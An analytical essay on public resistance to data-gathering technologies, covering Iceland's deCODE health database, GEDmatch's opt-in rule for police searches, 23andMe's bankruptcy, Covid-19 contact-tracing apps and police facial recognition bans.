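deCODE genetics, a company that the neurologist Kári Stefánsson co-founded in 1996, wanted to find the genes behind common diseases. Iceland suited this work because it had fewer than 300,000 people, good medical records and family trees going back centuries. Late in 1997 Stefánsson proposed a database of the whole country's medical records to the health minister, and he drafted the first version of the law himself, according to Gertz (2004), in *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement*. Parliament passed the Health Sector Database Act on 17 December 1998, and in January 2000 the government gave deCODE a 12-year licence.

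The database was to hold records of illnesses, treatment and living conditions for every Icelander, alive or dead. Hospitals would encrypt each patient's identity number before sending the data, and the data protection authority would encrypt it again. Researchers would send questions to deCODE and receive only statistics on groups of at least ten people. With further permission, deCODE could link the records to its family trees and to the DNA of people who had agreed to genetic research.

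People were included unless they opted out. Mannvernd, a group of doctors and scientists, urged them to opt out, arguing that medical research requires informed consent. Opt-outs came quickly at first, with about 9,000 in the first six months, according to Lewis, in *Iceland's Public Supports Database, But Scientists Object*. By December 2002, 20,381 of about 288,000 people had opted out, or 7 percent, according to Sigurdsson (2003), in *Decoding broken promises*. Sigurdsson belonged to Mannvernd and wrote as an opponent, but he also reports a Gallup poll from spring 2000, paid for by deCODE, in which 81 percent favoured the database and 10 percent opposed it. Most opponents therefore seem to have opted out, whereas few of the Californians who had asked to delay their smart meters went on to refuse them.

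A 7 percent loss would not have ruined the database. The most damaging legal challenge came from a teenager, Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, whose father had died in 1991. In February 2000 her guardian asked the Medical Director of Health to keep her father's records out of the database. He refused, because the Act let patients opt out only for themselves. She sued the state, and the Icelandic Supreme Court ruled in her favor on 27 November 2003 in *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland*.

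The court reasoned that she could not use her dead father's right to opt out, because such rights end at death. But it found that his records could reveal inherited traits that she might share, so her own privacy was at stake.

The judges then decided that the Act did not protect that privacy. They accepted that the encryption of identity numbers was practically unbreakable, but a person's age, town, marital status, education, job and illness could be enough to identify them, and the Act did not keep those details out of the database. It also did not specify what kinds of questions researchers could ask or what the answers could contain. Parliament had left all this to committees and regulators, and the court held that supervision could not replace clear rules in the law.

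Gertz, a legal scholar sympathetic to the result, thought the first step went too far. A living father's records reveal as much about his daughter as a dead father's, so the same argument might let her demand that he opt out. It is also unclear how distant a relative could use the argument, since grandchildren share a quarter of their DNA with a grandparent. The court did not address these cases, and it said very little about whether the state should have asked for consent.

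The project was in trouble before the ruling, which is often given as the reason the database was never built. Sigurdsson reports that deCODE and the data protection authority had not agreed on security, and that in October 2002 Stefánsson wrote to the National-University Hospital in Reykjavík to postpone their negotiations indefinitely. The hospital treated more than half the population, so the database would not have been useful without its records. Several doctors had also said they would refuse to hand over records. The Supreme Court noted that nobody had begun to compile the database, and that there was some doubt whether anyone would.

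The National Institutes of Health's *Iceland's Research Resources* (2004) gives a more hopeful account. In June 2004 deCODE was still working on its security plans, had agreements with several hospitals, and forecast that the database would be running within a year of approval. Approval never came, and deCODE never loaded any records.

Money and strategy also mattered. deCODE went public in July 2000, near the peak of the technology stock boom, and investors lost interest in genetics soon afterwards. By 2002, according to Sigurdsson, the database was no longer central to the company's plans. deCODE was also collecting data from volunteers who gave blood and signed consent forms. About 80,000 people, or 28 percent of the population, had joined by then.

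The project was cancelled, probably mainly because of privacy, since the disputes with the regulator and the doctors were about confidentiality. The case is less clear than the British one, because a richer company, or one without 80,000 volunteers, might have kept fighting and asked Parliament to amend the law.

The research continued with participants' consent. A migraine study, *Rare variants with large effects provide functional insights into the pathology*, reports about 155,000 participants, close to half of Iceland's population. At the 2002 refusal rate, the opt-out database would have included about 93 percent. Asking for consent therefore roughly halved the number of people included, but it gave deCODE DNA as well as health data, and the company went on to publish some of the best-known work in human genetics.

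Relatives became an issue again in 2013. With enough volunteers from a family and a good family tree, deCODE could estimate the DNA of relatives who had never given a sample. For example, a child inherits one of the father's two copies of any given piece of DNA, so if two of his children volunteer and carry different copies, the company knows both of his. That May, Iceland's data protection authority ruled that deCODE needed consent to keep using such estimates, which covered 280,000 living and dead Icelanders and were based on 120,000 volunteers, according to The Scientist's *Nordic Gene Study Requires Consent*.

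deCODE then proposed to calculate the estimates during each analysis without storing them, and the authority agreed, as *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation* recounts. This was a redesign, and a much smaller concession than a requirement to ask everyone. The relatives still contribute to the research without having agreed to it.

### GEDmatch and police searches

GEDmatch is a website where people upload consumer DNA test results to find relatives who tested with other companies. Its founders built it for hobbyists. In April 2018, after investigators used the site to search for his family, California police arrested the man known as the Golden State Killer, who later admitted to 13 murders from the 1970s and 1980s.

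In this method, called investigative genetic genealogy, a laboratory reads hundreds of thousands of places in the DNA from the crime scene, and investigators upload the result to a genealogy site as if it came from an ordinary user. The site lists people who share stretches of DNA, typically distant cousins. Genealogists then use public records to trace each cousin's family tree back to a shared ancestor, then forward to descendants of the right sex and age who lived in the right area. Finally, the police collect a suspect's DNA, for example from a discarded cup, and compare it with the DNA from the crime scene.

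Police forces adopted the method quickly. Within about a year and a half, it had helped police investigate more than 50 rapes and homicides in 29 states, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Stalemate in Use of DNA Profiles from Consumer Databases* (2019). BuzzFeed News counted nearly 70 suspects in 2019.

GEDmatch told its users about the police searches and said it allowed them only for murders and sexual assaults. It then made an exception for a violent assault in Utah, which led to the arrest of a 17-year-old. Well-known genealogists dropped GEDmatch and FamilyTreeDNA from their talks and urged people not to use either. DNAeXplained's *GEDmatch Implements Required Opt In for Law Enforcement Matching* (2019) described this as effectively a boycott.

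On 18 May 2019 GEDmatch changed its terms so that police searches covered only users who had opted in. Everyone else could still look for relatives as before, because the site restricted only the kits marked as police uploads, comparing them just with the kits of users who had opted in (The Legal Genealogist, *Law enforcement matching now opt-in only*). Curtis Rogers, one of the founders, called the new rule fairer (Shapiro 2019, *How a DNA database's new policy is changing police access*). He also said that the site had been discussing it before the Utah case, so the boycott may only have brought it forward.

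The number of searchable profiles fell overnight from more than 1.2 million to zero. Two weeks later, about 40,000 users had opted in, according to Science News' *Genealogy companies could struggle to keep clients' data from police*. PBS's *Use of online DNA databases by law enforcement leads to backlash* later reported more than 50,000, which was still about 95 percent below the original number.

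The cut from 1.2 million profiles to 50,000 reduced the chance of a successful search by almost the same proportion. If a search of 1.2 million profiles finds at least one useful cousin 60 percent of the time, and useful cousins are scattered at random among users, the chance of success is 1 − exp(−m), where m is the average number of useful cousins per search. A 60 percent chance means that m is about 0.92. With 50,000 profiles, m falls to 0.04 and the chance of success falls to about 4 percent.

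Investigators told BuzzFeed News that they were solving far fewer cases. CeCe Moore, who led this work at the company Parabon NanoLabs, told Science News that 40,000 profiles were too few to make searching worthwhile. She added that some of the data was permanently lost because users who had died could not opt in.

The searchable pool had partly recovered by November 2019, when about 185,000 of 1.3 million users had opted in. By the same calculation, that would raise the chance of success to about 13 percent. Meanwhile, a Florida judge had approved a warrant to search all of GEDmatch, including users who had not opted in, so the new terms protected users only from police without a warrant.

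Police could also use FamilyTreeDNA, which kept its users searchable unless they opted out. A public tally of criminal cases solved with genetic genealogy had passed 600 by the end of 2023. The backlash slowed police use of the method for perhaps a year or two but did not stop it.

GEDmatch was redesigned, with a much lower limit on police use. About 4 percent of users opted in to police searches in the first weeks, and 14 percent had by November. Most of the others probably had not logged in, read the emails or thought about it, so the low figure shouldn't be read as opposition to the police. Most Icelanders stayed in their database and most GEDmatch users stayed out of police searches largely because those were the defaults.

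### 23andMe's bankruptcy and the fall in test sales

The largest test of how customers behave came from 23andMe, which sells DNA tests for ancestry and health. On 23 March 2025 it filed for bankruptcy, planning to sell itself and the genetic data of more than 15 million customers, according to Science News' *What 23andMe's bankruptcy means for your genetic data*. Customers had reason to worry, because hackers had reached the data of about 7 million people in 2023 and nobody knew who the new owner would be. Fortune reported that California's attorney general reminded residents they could have their data deleted and their samples destroyed.

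By 10 June, 1.9 million customers had deleted their data, according to The Record's *23andMe leadership grilled by lawmakers demanding answers about data security*. That is about 13 percent of customers in eleven weeks, a high share for a privacy protest. It is nearly twice the share of Icelanders who opted out over four years and many times the 2 percent of Dutch consumers who had switched off remote meter readings.

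The true level of concern may have been higher. A court-appointed ombudsman reported that some customers allegedly had trouble logging in or deleting their data, according to IAPP's *US officials question 23andMe's ability to navigate data protection during bankruptcy*. But many customers had received their ancestry results years before, so deleting them was easier than giving up a working phone or an electricity supply. A non-profit controlled by Anne Wojcicki, the company's co-founder, eventually bought 23andMe for $305 million, including the data of about 13 million customers, and promised to keep its privacy policies.

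The alarm also spread to projects that had done nothing wrong. openSNP, a small volunteer site where people published their genetic data for research, closed on privacy grounds on 30 April 2025. Its owners cited 23andMe's bankruptcy and the fear of misuse.

23andMe went bankrupt mainly because too few people were buying tests. A customer needs only one test, because DNA doesn't change, so sales would eventually fall even if privacy concerns deterred nobody. Sales slowed across the industry from about the middle of 2018, within months of the Golden State Killer's arrest, but that timing alone doesn't show that privacy concerns caused the slowdown.

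The logistic curve shows why. Annual sales of a one-off purchase follow the slope of the adoption curve, which is

Sales = r × K × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the ceiling K already reached, and r is again the speed. Sales peak at 0.25 × r × K, when p is one half. When 90 percent of eventual buyers have a test, sales are 0.09 × r × K, which is 64 percent below the peak. A company that had hired staff for the peak year would be in serious trouble even without a privacy scandal.

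The companies disagreed about the cause. When 23andMe cut about 100 jobs in January 2020, Wojcicki suggested that privacy worries might be partly responsible. Ancestry, its biggest rival, cut a similar number weeks later and said that most early adopters had already bought a test, though it also mentioned the need to build trust. Both companies had an interest in blaming the general mood rather than their own products.

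A better check would compare sales at FamilyTreeDNA, which had opened its profiles to the FBI, with sales at Ancestry and 23andMe, which resisted police requests. If fear of the police drove the slump, FamilyTreeDNA's sales should have fallen more. But all three companies were private at the time, and none published the figures needed.

Saturation probably explains most of the fall in sales, because it would produce a steep drop at about the time one occurred, and because 23andMe still grew from about 10 million customers in 2019 to 15 million in 2025. Privacy concerns may have reduced the number of people willing to buy a test, but there is no good estimate of how many were discouraged. The 1.9 million deletions do not provide one, since they came from existing customers, seven years after sales began to slow.

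## Contact-tracing apps in the Covid-19 pandemic

A contact-tracing app uses a phone's Bluetooth radio to list other phones that come near it, so that it can warn their owners if the user later tests positive for Covid-19. About 50 countries had introduced one by 2021 (Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen et al., 2021, *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies*). Unlike DNA databases, which expose relatives who never gave a sample, the Bluetooth apps recorded only people who had installed them. Privacy objections still led Norway to withdraw its app and helped push several other European governments to a different design, but they probably had a much smaller effect on how many people installed the apps.

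### How a phone records its neighbours

Most of the apps worked in roughly the same way until somebody tested positive:

1. Each phone broadcasts a random code by Bluetooth and changes it every few minutes, so that nobody can follow the phone by listening for one code.
2. Any nearby phone with the app stores the code, the time and the strength of the signal.
3. The app estimates the distance from how much the signal has weakened, and the length of the meeting from how long it keeps picking up codes.
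4. After a couple of weeks the phone deletes the record.

The app that Britain eventually launched looked for contacts within about 2 metres for 15 minutes or more, according to *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson* (2025). Thompson ran the project from June to October 2020 and wrote the statement for the country's Covid-19 inquiry. Measuring distance was the weak point, because Bluetooth was not designed for it and pockets and bodies weaken the signal. The BBC's *UK virus-tracing app switches to Apple-Google model* reported that in British tests, the software sometimes could not tell a phone in a pocket 1 metre away from a phone in a hand 3 metres away.

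### Matching on a server or on the phone

Suppose Anna tests positive a few days after sitting next to Ben on a train. In a centralised system, her phone uploads the codes it has received, including Ben's. A government server matches each code to the phone that sent it, calculates who was at risk and alerts Ben. In a decentralised system, her phone uploads only the codes it has sent out. Every phone with the app regularly downloads the list of infected people's codes, and Ben's phone finds one it received on the train. The server has no record that Anna met Ben or that Ben received a warning.

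Health officials had good reasons to want a central server, which can count the warnings, show how the virus is spreading and pass contacts to human tracers. But whoever runs the server also holds a record of who met whom, which somebody could steal or use for another purpose. Decentralised matching also has a privacy risk. Li, Cobb and colleagues (2020), in *What Makes People Install a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App?*, point out that a user with a modified app could log where it received each code, and so work out which acquaintance was infected.

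In April 2020 about 300 academics signed a joint statement warning that centralised systems could become tools of surveillance. On 10 April Apple and Google had announced that they would build contact tracing into their phones' software. Health authorities could use it only if their apps matched contacts on the phone and did not collect locations. Governments could refuse those terms, but a centralised app would then work badly on iPhones, because Apple restricts other apps' use of Bluetooth while the phone is locked or the user is doing something else.

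### Britain's change of design

NHSX, the technology unit of England's health service, had started work on a centralised app in March, before the companies' announcement. It began a trial on the Isle of Wight on 5 May. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, said the national launch would follow in mid-May, according to Research Live's *UK drops centralised contact tracing app*.

On 15 June 2020, the head of NHSX and a colleague recommended abandoning the centralised app. Gould and Bailie (2020), in *NHS COVID 19 App*, reported that in the latest field trial it had detected 69 percent of contacts on Android phones but only 4 percent on iPhones, while a version built on the Apple and Google system detected 99 percent on both. The iPhones were sending codes but not receiving them from other phones, so an infected iPhone owner would have had almost no contacts to upload. The centralised app estimated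 distance more accurately, with an average error of about half a metre on simulated data. Gould and Bailie thought that neither version was ready to launch. Health Secretary Matt Hancock approved the switch on 18 June, and the decentralised app came out in England and Wales on 24 September.

Ministers and officials did not give privacy as their main reason for the switch. Gould (2025), in *Witness Statement of Matthew Gould*, told the inquiry that privacy concerns were "secondary to the technical performance", and his memo from the time supports him. But privacy policy contributed to the technical failure, because Apple would lift its Bluetooth restrictions only for apps that met its conditions. Hancock complained publicly that the British app would not work "because Apple won't change that system". Apple in effect had a veto, although it was neither a court nor a regulator. By their own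 account, the academics who opposed central databases had also influenced Apple and Google. Michael Veale, who belonged to the group that promoted decentralised matching, told the BBC that the Apple and Google system originated in the group's research.

The launch came four months after the date Hancock had promised, but that date was unrealistic because the centralised version of the app could not detect contacts on iPhones. Gould and Bailie expected that version to be ready by early July and its replacement by mid-August. If they were right about July, the switch delayed the launch by about twelve weeks. But the July date assumed that engineers would fix the iPhone fault, and according to Thompson, members of the original team did not claim to have done so until early August. The switch may therefore not have delayed the launch at all.

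Germany dropped its own plan for a central server in April and launched a decentralised app on 16 June, 100 days before Britain. Much of the British delay probably came from keeping the central server plan for too long, rather than from objections to it.

### Norway and France

Norway's app, Smittestopp, came out in April 2020 and collected more data than most. It uploaded users' GPS locations to a central server, often enough for live or nearly live tracking, and Amnesty International's *Norway* (2020) ranked it among the most alarming apps for privacy. That June the country's data protection authority said it intended to temporarily ban the app's data collection because it no longer considered the intrusion proportionate. The health institute suspended the app on 15 June, before the ban took effect, according to EDPB's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app*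 (2020). The institute also promised to delete the data it held.

Amnesty called this a major win for privacy, and the campaigners' account agrees with the regulator's. But few Norwegians were catching the virus that summer, which weakened the case for the app and made it easier to give up. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* argues that the legal debate in Norway dealt almost entirely with data protection rules and left out whether apps were a sensible response to the pandemic. A decentralised replacement that did not collect locations followed in December, so the backlash ended Norway's first app and set app-based tracing back by about six months.

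France released its app, StopCovid, in June 2020, matching contacts on a government server instead of using the Apple and Google system. A month later, only 3 percent of the population had installed it. On 22 October the government relaunched it as TousAntiCovid, adding infection figures and, soon afterwards, the form that people needed to leave home during lockdown. By the end of the year more than 10 million people, about 15 percent of the population, had activated it. A second wave of infections was under way, which would have encouraged people to install any app. But uptake rose about fivefold while the app kept the server that privacy advocates opposed, which suggests the server wasn't the main obstacle.

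### Uptake in eight countries

Ayalon, Turjeman and Redmiles (2023) collected uptake figures for Iceland, Australia, Germany, Italy and France from about a month after launch in *Exploring Privacy and Incentives Considerations in Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps*. The Singaporean figure and the later German one come from Kozyreva and colleagues, and the British one comes from Thompson. The Norwegian figure is based on the count of almost 600,000 active users in the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020).

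| Country | Where the data went | Share of people with the app |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Server | 82% (April 2021) |
| Iceland | Location record kept on the phone | 38% (first month) |
| England and Wales | Matching on the phone | 36% of adults (first three weeks) |
| Australia | Server | 24% (first month) |
| Germany | Matching on the phone | 19% (first month), about 30% (2021) |
| Italy | Matching on the phone | 12% (first month) |
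| Norway | Server, with locations | 11% active (first seven weeks) |
| France | Server | 3% (first month) |

The more private designs did not consistently attract more people. Australia's centralised app did better in its first month than the decentralised apps in Germany and Italy, and Iceland's did best of the voluntary apps although it recorded locations. The countries also differed in infection rates, publicity and trust in government, so the table doesn't rule out an effect of design, but it does suggest that other things mattered more. On the Isle of Wight, which has 140,000 people, the centralised British app was downloaded about 60,000 times in ten days, according to the BBC's *Coronavirus*. The BBC cautioned that the count might be too high, and the island had a great deal of publicity, but the central server evidently did not put most residents off.

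Low uptake did more damage to these apps than to most technologies, because a contact counts only if both people have the app. If a share u of the population uses it, and users are scattered at random, the app can record this share of all contacts:

Recordable contacts = u × u

An app can record a contact only if both people use it, so if users are spread evenly through the population, the app can record 67 percent of contacts at 82 percent uptake, 14 percent at 38 percent uptake, and about 1 percent at Norway's 11 percent uptake. A backlash that cut uptake from 30 to 20 percent would remove a third of the users but more than half of the recordable contacts. Families and colleagues often install an app together, so the true figures were probably somewhat higher.

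### Singapore's check-in rule

Singapore launched its app, TraceTogether, in March 2020 and later handed out wearable tokens that did the same job. Uptake was modest until October 2020, when the government announced that people would soon need the app or a token to check in at workplaces, shops and other public places. By early January 2021 nearly 80 percent of residents had signed up.

On 4 January a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Ministers had earlier said they would use it only to trace contacts. After public criticism, parliament passed a law in February that limited police use to serious crimes such as murder, kidnapping and terrorism. Uptake did not fall, and it had reached 82 percent by April, before the compulsory check-ins began in May.

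The Singapore case shows that a privacy scandal has little effect on adoption when people who refuse lose access to everyday places. The uptake figure is a much weaker measure of how Singaporeans felt, because someone who objected could collect a token, leave it in a drawer until the rule took effect, and still be counted as a user. The criticism did lead to a redesign of the rules within a month, which may also have reassured people who would otherwise have dropped out.

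### What the experiments found

Horvath, Banducci and James (2020), in *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, ran an experiment in Britain in May 2020, during the Isle of Wight trial. They showed each of 1,504 people five pairs of imaginary apps and asked which app in each pair they would install. The apps differed in who held the data, what they stored and for how long. People chose apps with a central database run by the National Health Service (NHS) in 55.9 percent of comparisons, decentralised apps in 47.6 percent, and apps with a central database run by the government in 45.9 percent.

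Changing the name of the organisation in charge of the server made a ten-point difference, while moving the data from a government server to the phone made a difference of less than two points. Horvath and colleagues also showed some randomly chosen participants a warning about data theft, which did not significantly change their choices. Participants could not reject both apps, so the experiment shows which design people preferred but not how many would have refused both.

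Li and colleagues avoided that problem by describing a single app to each of 1,963 Americans and asking whether they would install it. They varied where the matching happened, whether the app used location, who provided it, and which security risk the description mentioned, if any. 58.9 percent at least somewhat agreed that they would install the app, and the design choices had very small effects. People were more willing to install apps that collected locations because those apps offered benefits such as a map of places that many infected people had visited.

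Li and colleagues tested warnings that the data could be stolen, that strangers could identify infected users, and that the data could be used for other purposes. All three warnings made people more worried, but only the one about other purposes significantly reduced their willingness to install an app. In Singapore, contact-tracing data was used for other purposes.

Other studies have found conflicting results on whether people prefer apps that rely on a central server. Ayalon and colleagues cite three that found a preference for decentralised apps and three that found the opposite. Differences in how researchers described the apps probably explain part of this. Li and colleagues note that one study told participants that neighbours might identify infected users, a greater danger with decentralised matching, but did not mention data theft, a greater danger with a server. Most people had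 never heard of either design before the researchers described it, so their answers would depend heavily on the wording.

In June 2020 Ireland's health department commissioned a trial in which 821 people downloaded a test version of the national app and answered questions while using it. Half saw only the standard wording about data, and half also saw assurances in bold type, for example that nobody would share their data with outside companies. With the assurances, average trust was 5.9 rather than 5.7 on a seven-point scale, concern about privacy was 2.9 rather than 3.1, and 89 rather than 84 percent gave a phone number so that health workers could call them. The assurances did not improve people's understanding of what the app collected, and those who saw them did slightly worse on one question about it. The gains were small, but the assurances were easy to add, and the department used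 the result in the final version.

*Tracking and promoting the usage of a COVID-19 contact tracing app* (Munzert et al., 2021) used software on participants' phones to measure whether they installed Germany's app. Videos that explained the app or appealed to people's sense of duty had very little effect. Payments of 1, 2 or 5 euros raised uptake strongly, and a separate German field study that offered 10 euros also found an increase. Somebody who will install an app for 5 euros probably has no deep objection to it. But participants in the first study had already agreed to let a research firm monitor their phones, so the people who cared most about privacy were presumably missing from the sample.

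### Willingness and actual use

Before launch, surveys suggested far higher uptake than any voluntary app achieved. In Britain, about three-quarters of people said they were likely to install one. *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* reports that by December 2020 there had been more than 21 million downloads, equal to 56 percent of smartphone owners aged 16 and over, but only 28 percent of people were actively using the app. *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App* reports a similar shortfall in many countries.

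Four surveys in Germany between March and November 2020 covered 4,357 people in all. Before the country launched its contact-tracing app, between 55 and 64 percent of respondents found each of three hypothetical tracking apps acceptable. After the launch, 36 percent and then 41 percent said they had downloaded the real app, though judging by download figures, the true share was about 30 percent. Kozyreva and colleagues were puzzled that 55 to 56 percent accepted a severe version, one of the three hypothetical apps, even though people recognised it as a much greater threat to privacy. One explanation is that accepting a hypothetical app takes no effort, so the answers hardly distinguish a good design from a bad one.

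Fewer people installed contact-tracing apps than intended to, while more Californians kept smart meters than intended to, but in both cases most people stayed with the option that required no action.

### Privacy against the other reasons for refusing

In the Irish trial, 78 percent of the 1,209 smartphone owners rated their likelihood of installing the app above the midpoint of the scale before downloading anything. When asked to explain their rating, 19 percent mentioned privacy, including 73 percent of those who were unlikely to install the app, 40 percent of those in the middle of the scale and 3 percent of those who were likely to install it. People who mentioned privacy and were unlikely or undecided made up about 17 percent of the sample, which is a rough upper limit on the share of people privacy put off.

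If privacy was the only thing stopping the people who were concerned about it, removing that concern would have raised stated willingness to use the app by up to 17 percentage points. In Germany only about half of stated acceptance turned into downloads, so actual uptake might have risen by around 8 points. That estimate is generous, because some of these people would not have downloaded the app anyway. It is also based on an app that already matched contacts on the phone, and a more intrusive app might have lost more users over privacy.

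There were plenty of other reasons:

- **Little personal benefit.** An infected person's contacts gain from the warning, but the person who receives it may have to stay at home for ten days or more, possibly without pay. Li and colleagues found that beliefs about the app's benefits, and about whether other people would install it, influenced willingness more than beliefs about privacy and security risks.
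- **Doubts about whether it worked.** By January 2021 some 7 million Australians had downloaded their app, but by June it had identified just 17 close contacts in New South Wales, according to UNSW's *Do privacy concerns impact COVIDSafe app use?*. Australia had few infections at the time, which explains part of that figure. The same article describes a survey of 209 Australians in which privacy concerns did not lead people to avoid the app, though the sample is too small to settle much.
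- **Unsuitable phones.** The apps needed a fairly recent smartphone. The British inquiry's report of November 2026 found that they were hard to use for people without digital access or skills, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*.
- **Distrust of government.** In a trial in Newham, a diverse part of London, Thompson's team found three main barriers: people had not heard of the app, did not know about or believe in its privacy protections, or did not trust the government.

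Distrust and privacy concerns are hard to separate, and the Newham trial shows why redesigning an app to protect privacy may not help. The app already kept contacts on the phone, but that did not reassure people who did not believe it.

### Infections prevented in England and Wales

*The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant et al., 2021) estimated how many infections the app prevented up to the end of 2020. About 28 percent of the population of England and Wales used it regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million warnings. A model based on the number of warnings, and on how often the people who received them turned out to be infected, gave about 284,000 cases prevented. A comparison of neighbouring areas with similar characteristics but different uptake gave about 594,000. Allowing for uncertainty, the range was roughly 100,000 to 900,000. Each extra percentage point of uptake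 reduced cases by 0.8 percent on the first method and 2.3 percent on the second, figures that *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* also reports.

The comparison between areas could overstate the effect, since people in places where more of them install an app may also be more careful in other ways. The model depends on assumptions about how many people obeyed the warnings. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* later estimated that the app prevented about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths over its whole first year.

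If privacy concerns reduced uptake in England and Wales by 8 percentage points, as they might have in Ireland, the app would have prevented a further 6 to 18 percent of cases without them. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it combines an Irish survey, a German ratio and a British estimate. The app's late launch probably did less harm than the lower uptake, because few people in Britain were infected between June and September 2020.

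### An unusual case

The emergency affected both sides of this dispute. Governments wanted most adults to install a new kind of software within weeks, when people were afraid and confined to their homes, and Apple and Google, which normally compete, cooperated to build it. Regulators and engineers also moved unusually fast. Britain replaced its app three months after abandoning the original, whereas the Dutch parliament took 22 months to amend its smart meter law. A commercial product would have lacked the publicity and the appeal to public duty, but its maker would not normally need Apple and Google to agree on where it keeps its data.

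Germans also became less willing to give up privacy as the pandemic went on. In March 2020, 68 percent accepted government access to people's medical records as an emergency measure, but by November only 35 percent did, although infections were rising again. A forecaster who took the March figure as a guide to ordinary times would have badly overestimated public tolerance. Britain closed its app in April 2023 and Germany suspended its own soon afterwards because the emergency had ended, so the apps' later history is no guide to long-run adoption either.

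## Facial recognition by police and technology companies

Contact-tracing apps recorded only people who had installed them, but facial recognition works on anyone whose photograph is on file. Between 2019 and 2021 more than 20 American cities banned their police from using it, and several large technology companies withdrew products. Most of the city bans have survived, but they cover a small part of the country. In Britain, which had no such bans, police now scan millions of faces a year.

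### How software matches a face

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers, called a template, so that pictures of the same person give similar numbers. It then scores how alike two templates are. If the score passes a threshold the police have chosen, an officer sees a possible match and decides what to do (Garbett, 2026, *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*). Zoë Garbett is a Green Party politician who wants London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) to stop scanning crowds, but many of the figures in her report come from the Met.

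A retrospective search compares a photograph of an unknown person, taken from a criminal investigation, with pictures of people the police have arrested before. It usually concerns one suspect. Live scanning films everybody who walks past a camera and compares each face with a watchlist of wanted people, so it checks thousands of people who are not suspected of anything. British live systems immediately delete a face that matches nobody on the watchlist, as the Home Office (2025) explains in *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*.

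The entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) add up to about 4.0 million faces scanned in 240 live facial recognition deployments between January and August. Comparing each face with a watchlist of roughly 17,700 people makes about 70 billion comparisons. The Met confirmed 13 false alerts, or about one for every 5 billion comparisons. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alerts further, but the cameras would also miss more wanted people.

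### Wrongful arrests and unequal errors

Retrospective searches have caused the worst known mistakes. They often return a list of the closest faces, which the software can fill even if the culprit is not in the database. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, for stealing watches. A search had matched blurred shop footage to his old driving-licence photograph. He spent about 30 hours in custody. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based on a search result alone. In 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, filed two more wrongful-arrest suits, in Maryland and Florida, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026).

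Williams is Black, as are most of the Americans known to have been wrongly arrested in this way. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The gaps were much smaller in the most accurate algorithms.

Britain has had similar trouble. In December 2025 the data protection regulator, the ICO, complained that nobody had told it about bias in the algorithm that police across the country used for retrospective searches (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025). BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people the Met's live cameras wrongly flagged in a year were Black. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically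 significant.

Whether Black people received an unusually high share of false alerts depends on how many of the people scanned were Black. If three in ten were, more than twice their share of London's population, the chance that at least eight of ten false alerts would be for Black people is about 0.2 percent. But the algorithm may not be at fault. People tend to resemble others of the same ethnicity and sex, so a watchlist that includes many Black men will produce more false alerts for Black men even if the software treats every face alike.

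These errors brought civil rights groups into what might otherwise have been only a privacy dispute, and they gave politicians a simpler reason to act. "Facial recognition technology doesn't work," said a member of the Anchorage Assembly who voted for a ban in the city (Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*). But improvements in the software weaken this argument and strengthen the privacy argument, because accurate software is better at tracking people.

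### American bans and what became of them

In 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban government use of facial recognition, citing concerns about privacy, civil liberties and accuracy (New Jersey State Policy Lab, 2026). Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, soon followed (MultiState), and Boston and Portland, Oregon, did so later. By May 2021 at least seven states and nearly two dozen cities had limited government use of the technology (*US states push back against use of facial recognition by police*, The Star, 2021).

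The push for city bans then stalled. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 city bans by the end of 2020, five more in 2021 and none in 2022. Anchorage adopted one in 2023. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributes the change to rising crime and heavier lobbying by the companies that sell the software.

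Virginia dropped its ban on local police use of facial recognition in July 2022, a year after approving it, and adopted guidelines that allow broad use. California barred police from running the software on body-camera video for three years, then let the law lapse at the start of 2023. New Orleans replaced its ban in July 2022 with rules that let police request searches for serious crimes. If no other city has repealed its ban, a little over 20 remain.

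By the end of 2024, fifteen states had limits on police use of facial recognition, about twice as many as in 2021, according to Laperruque's *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2025). Most of these laws allow searches under certain conditions, such as a warrant or a serious crime. In American law, the backlash therefore began with bans and moved towards regulation.

Some officers worked around the bans. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reported that police in Madison, Wisconsin, said they could still use matches that businesses gave them, and that police in Easthampton, Massachusetts, could use matches from other law enforcement agencies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had warned cities about this gap, since many small forces relied on state agencies for searches anyway. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police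 in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. It found only a handful of requests in San Francisco and at least 13 in Austin, so the bans probably still prevented most searches there.

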